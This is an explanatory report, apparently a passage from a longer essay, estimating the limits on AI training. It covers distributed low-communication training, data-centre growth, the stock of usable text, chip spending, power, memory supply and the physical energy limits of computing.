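Ordinary training does not split into independent pieces, because every step starts from the combined result of the last. Researchers have reduced how often machines need to combine their results. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Each worker, usually a group of chips, receives a full copy of the model with parameters θ.
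2. Worker i trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, for example 500, without contacting the others. It ends with parameters θ_i.
3. Each worker sends the difference, θ − θ_i. A second optimisation procedure averages the differences and uses the average to update the shared model. It also takes account of the direction of earlier updates, which makes progress steadier.
4. All workers receive the new model and start again.

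In the original experiments, eight workers trained models of up to 400 million parameters about as well as ordinary training does, while communicating 500 times less. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in parts while computation continues, using 4 bits for each number. In further work at Google, using more workers made the model slightly worse for the same amount of data, but this penalty shrank as models grew.

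The saving is large enough to change which links are usable. Take the trillion-parameter model again, and suppose that a step takes 10 seconds. A round of 500 steps then takes 5,000 seconds. At 4 bits per parameter the workers exchange 4 × 10^12 bits, which takes 400 seconds over a 10-gigabit link and 40,000 seconds over a 100-megabit home line. If computation stops during the exchange, the share of time spent computing is

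5,000 / (5,000 + 400) = 93% over the 10-gigabit link

5,000 / (5,000 + 40,000) = 11% over the home line

Memory is a worse problem for home computers. In DiLoCo, each worker must hold the whole model, which takes 2 terabytes, far more memory than any phone or ordinary PC has. Splitting the model among several homes would bring back constant communication, because each part needs the output of the part before it.

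Successful training runs over the internet have used data-centre servers. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent 83% of the time computing, compared with 96% when all the servers were in the United States. The worldwide run therefore needed about a fifth more chip time than it would have with no waiting.

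As of March 2026, the largest model trained over the internet was Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens of training data. Its developers let anyone with suitable hardware join or leave during training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed

6 × 7.2 × 10^10 × 1.1 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Nobody has connected close to a leading company's number of chips in this way, so the gap with Grok 4 is due to hardware and money as well as communication.

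### The largest single sites

AI companies have mostly avoided the problem by putting more chips in one place. Epoch AI tracks the record for computing capacity in a single data centre, and some of the successive records are below.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 370,000 |
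| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

If 690,000 H100s ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they could do all the computation for Covenant-72B in about half an hour.

The record has since passed to Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes as the world's largest in November 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and that three other sites would have about a million each by mid-November, but construction often runs late. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 reached its projected size, Horinger is about as large as the record holder of August 2024.

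For most sites, Epoch AI estimates power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then divides it by the power needed per chip to estimate the number of chips. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the power requirement of Colossus 1 at 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. A site with the same power but newer chips would have more computing capacity, so a wrong guess about the chip type can make the capacity estimate wrong even if the power estimate is good. Epoch AI expects four in five of its estimates for record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value.

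Epoch AI's fitted trend shows growth of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every 7 months. Calculating from only the first and last records is less reliable. It gives 3.8 times a year for August 2024 to March 2026, but 3.5 if the period ends two months later. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, the fitted rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. Pilz and colleagues found slower growth of 2.5 times a year, but they covered 2019 to 2025 and included every system that ranked among the top ten when it opened, so the difference doesn't prove that growth has accelerated.

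Growth in the size of the largest site may already have paused. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a jump to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. The record for a site's power capacity has doubled every 10 months, more slowly than the record for computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and suggested that companies might spread training over several locations instead.

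An owner can divide a data centre among many jobs or connect several for one, so the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training system. Epoch AI considers connected sites uncommon so far, and says companies have shown them to work only below the largest scale. Connected sites have more potential than home computers. The New Carlisle site's 690,000 H100-equivalents were only 3.4% of all those sold by the end of 2025, so most AI chips are in other data centres, where they already have enough memory and can get fast fibre links.

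## Estimating how much data exists and how much AI can use

Training needs data as well as connected chips. The world's storage devices can hold roughly 10^22 bytes. But language models learn mainly from text, and all the text on the searchable web would fill about a five-millionth of that space. The total is still worth estimating because people often quote it as though AI could learn from all of it.

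### How much the world stores

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that all storage media, from paper to hard disks, could hold 2.9 × 10^20 bytes in 2007, and that this capacity had grown 23% a year since 1986. They later revised the figures to 3.1 × 10^20 bytes and about 25%. They assumed the best possible compression and counted every copy, so ten copies of a film count ten times. At 23% annual growth, the original 2007 estimate would reach 12 zettabytes (1.2 × 10^22 bytes) by 2025.

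Recent estimates come close to that. IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* gives 7.9 zettabytes for 2021. IDC, a market research firm, sells its full reports, so outsiders cannot easily check its method. *Storage Trends & Outlook 2026* (Kaese, 2026) cites an IDC forecast of nearly 20 zettabytes for 2029, almost double the 2025 figure, which puts 2025 at about 10 zettabytes. Growth would then be only 6% a year from 2021 to 2025 and 19% a year from 2025 to 2029, so the two IDC estimates are probably not comparable.

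Shipments provide a separate check. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*, report that manufacturers shipped about 1.65 zettabytes of hard disk and 1.0 of flash memory in 2025, and 0.18 of tape in 2024. Suppose that every device lasts five years, as the analyst Monroe (2025), in *Like Nothing We've Ever Seen Before*, assumes for business storage, and that shipments grew steadily at their average rates since 2012. For disks, which grew 12% a year, the installed total is

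1.65 × (1 + 1/1.12 + 1/1.12^2 + 1/1.12^3 + 1/1.12^4) = 6.6 zettabytes

Flash adds 3.1 and tape 0.8, for a total of 10.5. If devices last seven years instead, the total is about 13. Nobody knows how much of this space is full or how much of the content is duplicated.

The most common mistake in estimating how much data exists is to count the data the world creates instead of the data it keeps. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026) estimates that the world generated 6.9 petabytes a second in 2025, or 218 zettabytes over the year, about 20 times what all storage devices can hold. Only a tenth of this data was original. Most of the data generated disappears almost at once, like the frames of a video call. According to IDC figures in FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data*, people and machines created or copied 64.2 zettabytes in 2020 and kept less than 2% of it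 into 2021.

### What became of Kryder's law

Hard disks once improved faster than chips. Between about 1990 and 2005, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk rose from 100 million to 110 billion, or 60% a year. This trend became known as Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. In 2009 Kryder projected that, at 40% growth a year, a small 40-terabyte drive would cost about $40 by 2020.

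Progress slowed almost immediately. *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, notes on a conference of storage specialists, dates the slowdown to about 2010 and puts growth since then at 11% a year. Lauhoff and Shahidi put it at 8.5% a year from 2012 to 2025. Density in 2025 was 19 times its 2005 level, but growth of 40% a year would have made it more than 800 times as high. *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* reports that Seagate now ships 40-terabyte drives, but at the average 2025 price of $15 a terabyte, one would cost $600. These drives heat each spot on the disk as they write to it, which may speed up progress again.

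Total storage kept growing because customers bought more drives. Mellor (2026) reports in *Seagate HAMRing customers* that Seagate shipped 34% more capacity in its latest quarter than a year earlier, with 89% of it going to data centres and other large business users. A shortage of disks could raise costs for AI companies, but it would hardly affect how much text they can train on.

### Counting text in tokens

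The most detailed estimate of the text available for training comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later updated with figures for 2024. They count public text written by people, and for the searchable web they proceed as follows:

1. Google's index contains about 250 billion pages. The 95% confidence interval runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
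2. The average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text. This figure comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most open training datasets.
3. A token takes up about 4 bytes.

250 × 10^9 × 7,000 / 4 = 4.4 × 10^14 tokens

The paper's central estimate is 510 trillion tokens rather than 440 trillion, because it comes from multiplying ranges of possible values, and those ranges are lopsided. The interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. At 4 bytes each, 510 trillion tokens come to 2 petabytes, which would fit on about 50 of Seagate's largest drives.

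As a check, the researchers also estimated how much text people upload. Their estimate for 2024 was 180 to 500 trillion tokens. Adding up earlier years gave them 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach.

Much of this text is useless for training. Web pages repeat one another, and many contain only menus, advertising or spam. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues describe, ordinary filtering reduced a sample of Common Crawl to 20% of its size, and the best model was trained on only half of what remained. Common Crawl has about 130 trillion tokens, so the same treatment would leave 13 trillion. The researchers assume that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates, which would be 50 to 200 trillion tokens of the searchable web.

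How strictly a developer should filter training text depends on how much computation is available. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites supporting evidence from experiments that compared repeating good text with adding new but worse text. A developer with little computation can train on the best pages alone. With much more computation, those pages would have to be repeated so many times that new, mediocre pages become more valuable. The paper itself studies mixtures in which only one source is unlimited and the others are very scarce.

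Restricted access reduces the stock further. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (10^15) tokens, but using private messages would violate their writers' privacy, and competing companies control the platforms. Website owners can also block AI companies' crawlers or demand payment. Villalobos and colleagues adjust for quality and repetition but not for this kind of refusal. If owners withheld a third of the usable text, the stock would last about six months less, because training datasets have been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The loss could matter more if owners withheld the best sources, such as newspapers and books.

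### How much data a model needs

A language model trains by predicting the next token, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers at DeepMind described the loss with a formula in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Of the six operations that training takes per parameter for each token, two go into making the prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. The total computation is

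C = 6ND

For a fixed C, a developer can choose a larger model or more data. The loss is lowest when a small percentage increase in either would help equally. Because α and β are nearly equal, this happens at a roughly constant ratio of tokens to parameters, about 20. Substituting N = D/20 gives

C = 6D^2 / 20, so D = √(20C / 6)

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs 18 trillion tokens and a model with 0.9 trillion parameters, while a run of 10^28 FLOP needs 180 trillion tokens and 9 trillion parameters. A hundredfold rise in computation requires only ten times the data, because the model also grows tenfold. Forecasts that assume data must grow in proportion to computation therefore predict a shortage much too early.

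Developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A small model costs less to run, so it can be worth training one on more data than the formula recommends. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, Meta found the best ratio to be about 40.

Many recent models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. Experiments from January 2025 suggest that a model using one in 32 of its parameters needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. That raises the ratio from 40 tokens per parameter to about 240, so the formula becomes D = √(240C / 6).

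| Computation | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 240 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 18 trillion | 63 trillion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 58 trillion | 200 trillion |
| 10^28 FLOP | 180 trillion | 630 trillion |

The formula applies only to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies spend part of their computation on later stages that need little new text, so putting a model's total computation into the formula overstates how much data the model needs.

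### When the text runs out

The first version of the forecast, in 2022, had high-quality text running out before 2026. The update gave a range of 2026 to 2032 for all usable public text, with 2028 as the median. We can reproduce the median with a short calculation. The updated forecast allows for several passes over the same text, which raises the stock to the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens. The largest known datasets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion. At 2.4 times a year, growth from 10 trillion takes

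ln(400 / 10) / ln 2.4 = 4.2 years

which leads to 2028. Starting from 15 trillion brings the date forward by less than half a year. By the formula, training on 400 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter takes 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4. At 240 per parameter it takes only 4 × 10^27, or eight times that estimate. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for a milder departure from the ratio and found that it would bring the shortage forward by a year.

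The datasets companies disclosed in 2025 were in line with the forecast. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 a year earlier. The exact match with the forecast is a coincidence, since the two models come from different companies. Researchers have no agreed measure of quality, so it is impossible to settle whether high-quality text ran out before 2026.

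By 2026, researchers were treating the shortage as a present problem. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write that computation is increasingly outgrowing the supply of high-quality data, and ask how to get the most from a limited amount. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies what a developer could achieve with a fixed set of distinct tokens and unlimited computation. The paper notes that the Chinchilla law cannot answer this question because its data term, D, counts a token read for the tenth time the same as a new one.

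### Repeating the same text

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in 2023. They trained models on the same text several times and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same result. With U distinct tokens and R repeats after the first pass, their formula is approximately

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Training on a dataset four times is as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much unique data. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much, and even endless repetition would be equivalent to only 16 times. These estimates come from datasets of less than a trillion tokens. Larger datasets may already contain the same facts many times in different words, so repeating them may lose its value sooner.

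The formula also overestimates the value of many passes over the same text, because it implies that another pass never hurts. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows that the formula misses this effect. Lovelace and colleagues find that beyond some point, extra computation should go into a larger model instead of another pass. In their tests, strong weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero throughout training, reduced the measure of overfitting by about 70%.

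*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports further gains from training several models on the same text and combining their predictions. All these methods use extra computation to make up for scarce data, but the gains level off. Five passes over the same text are worth about 4.5 times the original data, which supports 20 times as much computation under the square-root rule. Datasets are growing 2.4 times a year, so repetition delays the limit by less than two years. The 2028 forecast already includes this delay, so we should not add it again.

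### Training on text that models write

OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people would have to type for eight hours a day to write twice that much, and that this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model's output contains less variety than the text it learned from. If a rare expression appears on average once in a sample the size of the training set, it will be missing by chance from 37% of such samples, and a new model trained on one of those will never see it. When each model is trained on the previous one's output, rare material disappears over several generations and the text becomes more uniform, an effect known as model collapse. Mixing in human text and deliberately varying the output both reduce the problem.

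More encouragingly, *Pre-training under infinite compute* finds that a model trained partly on text generated by an earlier model can outperform the best ordinary training on the same data. This probably works as careful repetition does, by drawing more out of the original text. Although a model can explain a theorem in twenty ways, it cannot report the result of an experiment that nobody has described. Model-written text therefore postpones the data limit for general knowledge, but nobody has shown by how much.

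### Tasks with checkable answers

The situation is different when a program can check the output. A model attempts a mathematics problem many times, the checker identifies the correct attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to them. For programming, the checker can run the code against tests. Each check shows whether an attempt worked, which is information the model's training text did not contain. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way by playing against itself, without any human games. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to prove geometry theorems entirely from computer-generated examples.

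Sceptics argue that such training only makes language models more reliable at what they could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models with and without this training many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the others overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. If the training had taught new abilities, the trained models should have stayed ahead. But the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so they are weak evidence about longer training. AlphaZero also shows that learning from checked results can produce abilities that were absent at the start.

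In mathematics, programming and games, AI can train on tasks whose answers a program can check, which can remove the limit set by the amount of human text. Progress there depends on computation and on a supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. No program can reliably check work such as judging a legal argument or writing a good novel, and it is unclear how much of the skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to such work. Scientific questions often have definite answers, but checking them may require an experiment that takes months.

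The shortage of text also results from how models currently learn. Someone who read 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 50 years would get through about 3.3 billion tokens, less than a four-thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3. The comparison is not exact, because people also learn from seeing and doing, but it suggests that a better learning method could get much more out of existing text.

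## Estimating how much further computing power can grow

Training on tasks with checkable answers needs computation more than it needs text, so its future depends on how much hardware companies can add. The stock of AI chips should reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. It would still grow about 11-fold by 2032 if spending stops rising, and 35-fold if spending rises 30% a year. Ordinary chips could physically reach about 1,000 times the 2026 total, but probably not before 2040. Money, electricity and factories limit growth until 2032, after which the energy needed for each operation becomes more important.

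### Spending

The market research firm TrendForce expects the nine largest cloud companies to spend $957 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Some of that money goes to ordinary computing rather than AI. Epoch AI estimates capital spending on AI by all companies at about $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output.

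Forecasters have underestimated this growth. A year earlier, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) gave little more than half the current figure. It excluded ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but one company cannot account for the difference of over $400 billion.

Some large cloud companies can no longer cover their capital spending with the cash their operations bring in. Epoch AI fitted trends for five companies and found that capital spending was growing 70% a year, while cash from operations was growing only 23%. On those trends, spending overtakes cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Wang (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, reports that in that quarter Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than its operations brought in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. All of these companies remain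 profitable, because their accounts spread the cost of equipment over several years. But Amazon, Alphabet and Meta now need savings, loans or new shares to increase their spending further.

Investors have become less willing to pay for growth in computing power. Alphabet's shares had their largest one-day fall ever, 12.6%, after its results, which reflected concern about AI spending as well as weak advertising revenue. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The rating agency S&P expects the largest spenders to run short of cash in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

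Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cites nearly $50 billion lent for data centres and chips for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic announced the project when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the chip loan, where Broadcom had promised to cover most losses, but wanted 8.5% on a smaller part without that promise. The loans are good evidence that lenders will pay for computing power before the revenue exists, but weaker evidence for the future, because they came before the fall in shares and rely on guarantees from suppliers, including Google, whose parent company now spends more than it takes in.

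If spending rises 60% in 2027 and price-performance improves at its long-run rate of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year, the computing power added that year would be 2.1 to 2.2 times the amount added in 2026. If spending can rise only as fast as the companies' cash from operations, it would be 1.6 to 1.7 times.

### Electric power

The world's data centres will have about 155 gigawatts of power capacity in 2026, 29% more than in 2025, according to a TrendForce release that ohsem.me (2026) reprinted. The increase of 35 gigawatts covers computing of every kind.

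OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much of this AI needs. Its data-centre capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Each added H100-equivalent therefore took

1.3 gigawatts / 1.3 million = 1.0 kilowatt

Pilz and colleagues found that the computing leading AI systems do per watt rises 34% a year, which lowers the power needed per H100-equivalent to about 0.75 kilowatts in 2026. The 33 million H100-equivalents projected for that year would then need 25 gigawatts, or about 70% of all new data-centre capacity. Because AI already takes most new capacity, it cannot grow much faster than total capacity by taking a larger share.

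If yearly additions of power keep growing 29% and efficiency improves 34%, the computing power added each year can grow by a factor of

1.29 × 1.34 = 1.7

If efficiency improves at the faster rate seen in Nvidia's best chips, doubling every 1.6 years, computing capacity would grow by a factor of 2.0 a year. Capacity can grow faster than the power supply because more efficient chips do more computing with the same power. People often overlook this and conclude that AI capacity can grow only 29% a year, the growth rate of power.

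Companies can also build faster than the trend if they pay enough. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive has put the full cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at up to $50 billion, and most of that goes to chips and other equipment. Leaving a finished building full of chips idle would cost a company far more than a gas turbine, so it can afford expensive electricity. Delivery time is the harder problem, since large American power plants have taken two to six years to build.

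### Chip factories, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines three products that come from different production lines. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the die. The third is advanced packaging, which joins the die and the memory closely enough to exchange data at high speed. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version CoWoS.

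Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon bought over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The other 88% of dies went into products such as phones and ordinary processors, so AI companies could in principle outbid those buyers and get about eight times as many dies without new factories. They cannot do the same with packaging or HBM, because they already buy nearly all of both.

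Packaging capacity has grown quickly. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Based on the midpoint of each range, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. This growth eased the packaging shortage. Epoch AI finds that the four designers' share of packaging fell to 80–85%, while HBM became scarcer.

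Memory is now the tightest of the three. Its share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Cloud companies also need ordinary server memory, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for it will rise about 270% in 2026. Prices for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could rise another 70% to 140% in 2027. The combined supply of both kinds of memory, measured in bits, would grow only 27% that year, with new factories adding to output in the second half.

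TrendForce estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If so, the money left for everything else would change by a factor of

1.5 × 0.32 / 0.53 = 0.9

Spending would rise by half, but the companies would have a tenth less to spend on processors, buildings and power equipment. The 68% is probably too high. It implies that nine companies would buy about $940 billion of memory in 2027, while Gartner (2026), another research firm, expects worldwide memory sales of just over $1 trillion. That would leave very little for phones, PCs and all other buyers. But even with a much smaller share, part of the extra spending would go to higher prices for the same memory. Server numbers are consistent with this. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) gives growth of 31% in servers against about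 90% in capital spending, although each new server also contains more computing power.

Computing power can grow faster than memory. In Nvidia's chips, arithmetic speed per byte of memory has grown by a factor of about 1.32 a year. If that continues, a 27% increase in memory would allow computing power to grow by a factor of 1.27 × 1.32 = 1.7. The extra arithmetic is less useful, because the chips spend more time waiting for data. Manufacturers could also make more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and less ordinary server memory, which would allow more growth in AI chips.

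| Input | Latest figure | Possible yearly growth in computing power added |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 60% rise forecast for 2027 | 2.1 to 2.2 times |
| Spending out of cash from operations only | 23% a year | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| Electric power | 29% rise in 2026 | 1.7 to 2.0 times |
| Logic dies | AI took 12% of supply in 2025 | Not yet a limit |
| Advanced packaging | 87% rise in 2025 | 1.9 times, more with better chips |
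| Memory | 27% rise in bits forecast for 2027 | About 1.7 times |

The scarcest input alone limits how much computing power is added each year, so growth in these additions is likely to slow from its recent 2.5 times a year towards 1.7, unless memory makers expand faster than TrendForce expects.

### Do longer lead times slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted a slowdown for a different reason. Investors do not know how much a much larger AI system will earn, so they expand in steps of perhaps ten times and look at the returns before the next step. Larger steps also take longer to complete:

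| What a developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

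The sums are a developer's total investment in computing, not the price of the building. On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year between the plan and the finished system, so investors wait that much longer for evidence. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the lengthening delays to push that back to around 2035.

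So far, spending has done the opposite. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The loans for Anthropic show that some investors will fund the next step before they see returns. Construction has also been quicker than the table suggests. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. The original argument used Meta's Hyperion site, expected in late 2029 or 2030, as an example of a long lead time, but Epoch AI now projects that Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

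However, there have been some delays. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The size of the largest single site has probably stopped growing until the second half of 2027. The memory shortage is the clearest example of a delay, because no amount of money in 2026 can buy memory from a factory that opens in late 2027.

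The argument was therefore wrong about investors and data centres, at least for 2025 and 2026, but it may be right about factories. Developers could avoid factory lead times by taking packaging and memory from other buyers, but little of either is now left to take. Epoch AI thought the added delay per tenfold increase might be only half its estimate. Later evidence supports a smaller and later slowdown than the five years it predicted for OpenAI.

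### Two projections to 2032

Both projections start with 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, of which companies added 33 million during the year. Both assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. In the first, spending stays at the 2026 level. In the second, spending rises 30% a year, so each year's additions are 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 times the previous year's, which is about what power and memory seem to allow. Spending would then reach $4.8 trillion in 2032, or about 4% of current world output.

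| Year | Added, flat spending | Total | Added, rising spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 43 million | 96 million | 56 million | 109 million |
| 2028 | 56 million | 152 million | 94 million | 203 million |
| 2029 | 73 million | 224 million | 159 million | 362 million |
| 2030 | 94 million | 318 million | 269 million | 631 million |
| 2031 | 123 million | 441 million | 455 million | 1,086 million |
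| 2032 | 159 million | 600 million | 769 million | 1,855 million |

The total grows 11-fold in one case and 35-fold in the other. Price-performance is the same in both, so the whole difference comes from spending. The difference is still only 14% at the end of 2027, because most of the hardware in use by then exists in either case. A crash in AI investment would therefore take several years to have its full effect on the world's computing power.

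Spending is also the less certain of the two assumptions. With flat spending, a price-performance gain of 20% a year gives 450 million H100-equivalents in 2032, and a gain of 49%, the recent rate, gives 1,050 million, a range of 2.4 times. If price-performance improves 30% a year and spending keeps rising 70%, the total is 7 billion, or 12 times the total with flat spending. But spending in 2032 would then be $24 trillion, about a fifth of current world output. People who extend the growth rates of the 2020s to 2032 assume this level of spending, usually without noticing it. Spending could reach that level only if AI had already made the world economy much larger.

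Supplying enough electricity would be difficult under the projection with rising spending. If hardware added in 2026 needs 0.75 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and efficiency improves 34% a year, flat spending would require about 130 gigawatts of new capacity by 2032, and rising spending about 360. For comparison, the United States generates about 500 gigawatts on average. The consulting firm McKinsey has projected that AI data centres will need 156 gigawatts by 2030. Including existing sites, the projection with flat spending implies roughly 140 gigawatts in that year, and the one with rising spending 230.

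Neither projection subtracts worn-out chips. If companies had scrapped everything they installed before 2027, the flat total for 2032 would be 9% lower.

### The minimum energy of erasing a bit

In the longer term, growth in computing power depends on how much computing a given amount of electricity can do. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a lower bound on the energy needed to erase information, which ordinary computers do constantly.

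Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Physicists measure the number of possible states by entropy, and for two equally likely states it is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the cell to 0 leaves one possible state, with an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that requires heat of at least

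E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin,

E = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

Cooling the chip lowers the bound, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

An H100 uses up to 700 watts and performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so each operation takes

700 / (1.979 × 10^15) = 3.5 × 10^-13 joules

This is 120 million times Landauer's bound. With efficiency doubling every 1.6 years, chips would take 43 years to close the gap. The two figures describe different things, so we can't assume the whole gap is available.

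An 8-bit operation erases many bits. A circuit that multiplies two numbers has hundreds of logic gates, and most gates have two inputs and one output, so they lose information each time they operate. If we assume, for illustration, that an operation erases 1,000 bits, the gap shrinks to 120,000.

Reliable switches also need more energy than Landauer's bound. Random heat can flip a switch with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds it in place. At the bound, this probability is one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If each switches a billion times a second and the chip may make one error about every three hours, the probability of an error per switching operation must be about 10^-24. That requires E = 55 kT, or 80 times the bound, which leaves a gap of a factor of about 1,500.

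Most of the rest goes into moving data. To send a signal along a wire, a chip has to charge the wire. Sending one bit one millimetre takes about 10^-13 joules, nearly a third of what the H100 uses for an operation. Reading a bit from HBM takes about 40 times as much energy as sending it one millimetre. Smaller transistors do little to reduce this energy use.

### How far ordinary chips can go

In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the energy used by switching, wires and leaking current. They estimated that conventional chips could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. Dividing their figure by the H100's 8-bit efficiency gives a ratio of about 1,700, but that counts the switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers as an improvement in the chip.

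A B200 does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 with about 1.4 times the power, so it has already achieved a factor of 1.75 of the possible gain in energy efficiency. If efficiency grows 34% a year from 2023, chips would reach the estimated limit in 2041, or in 2035 at the faster rate for Nvidia's best chips.

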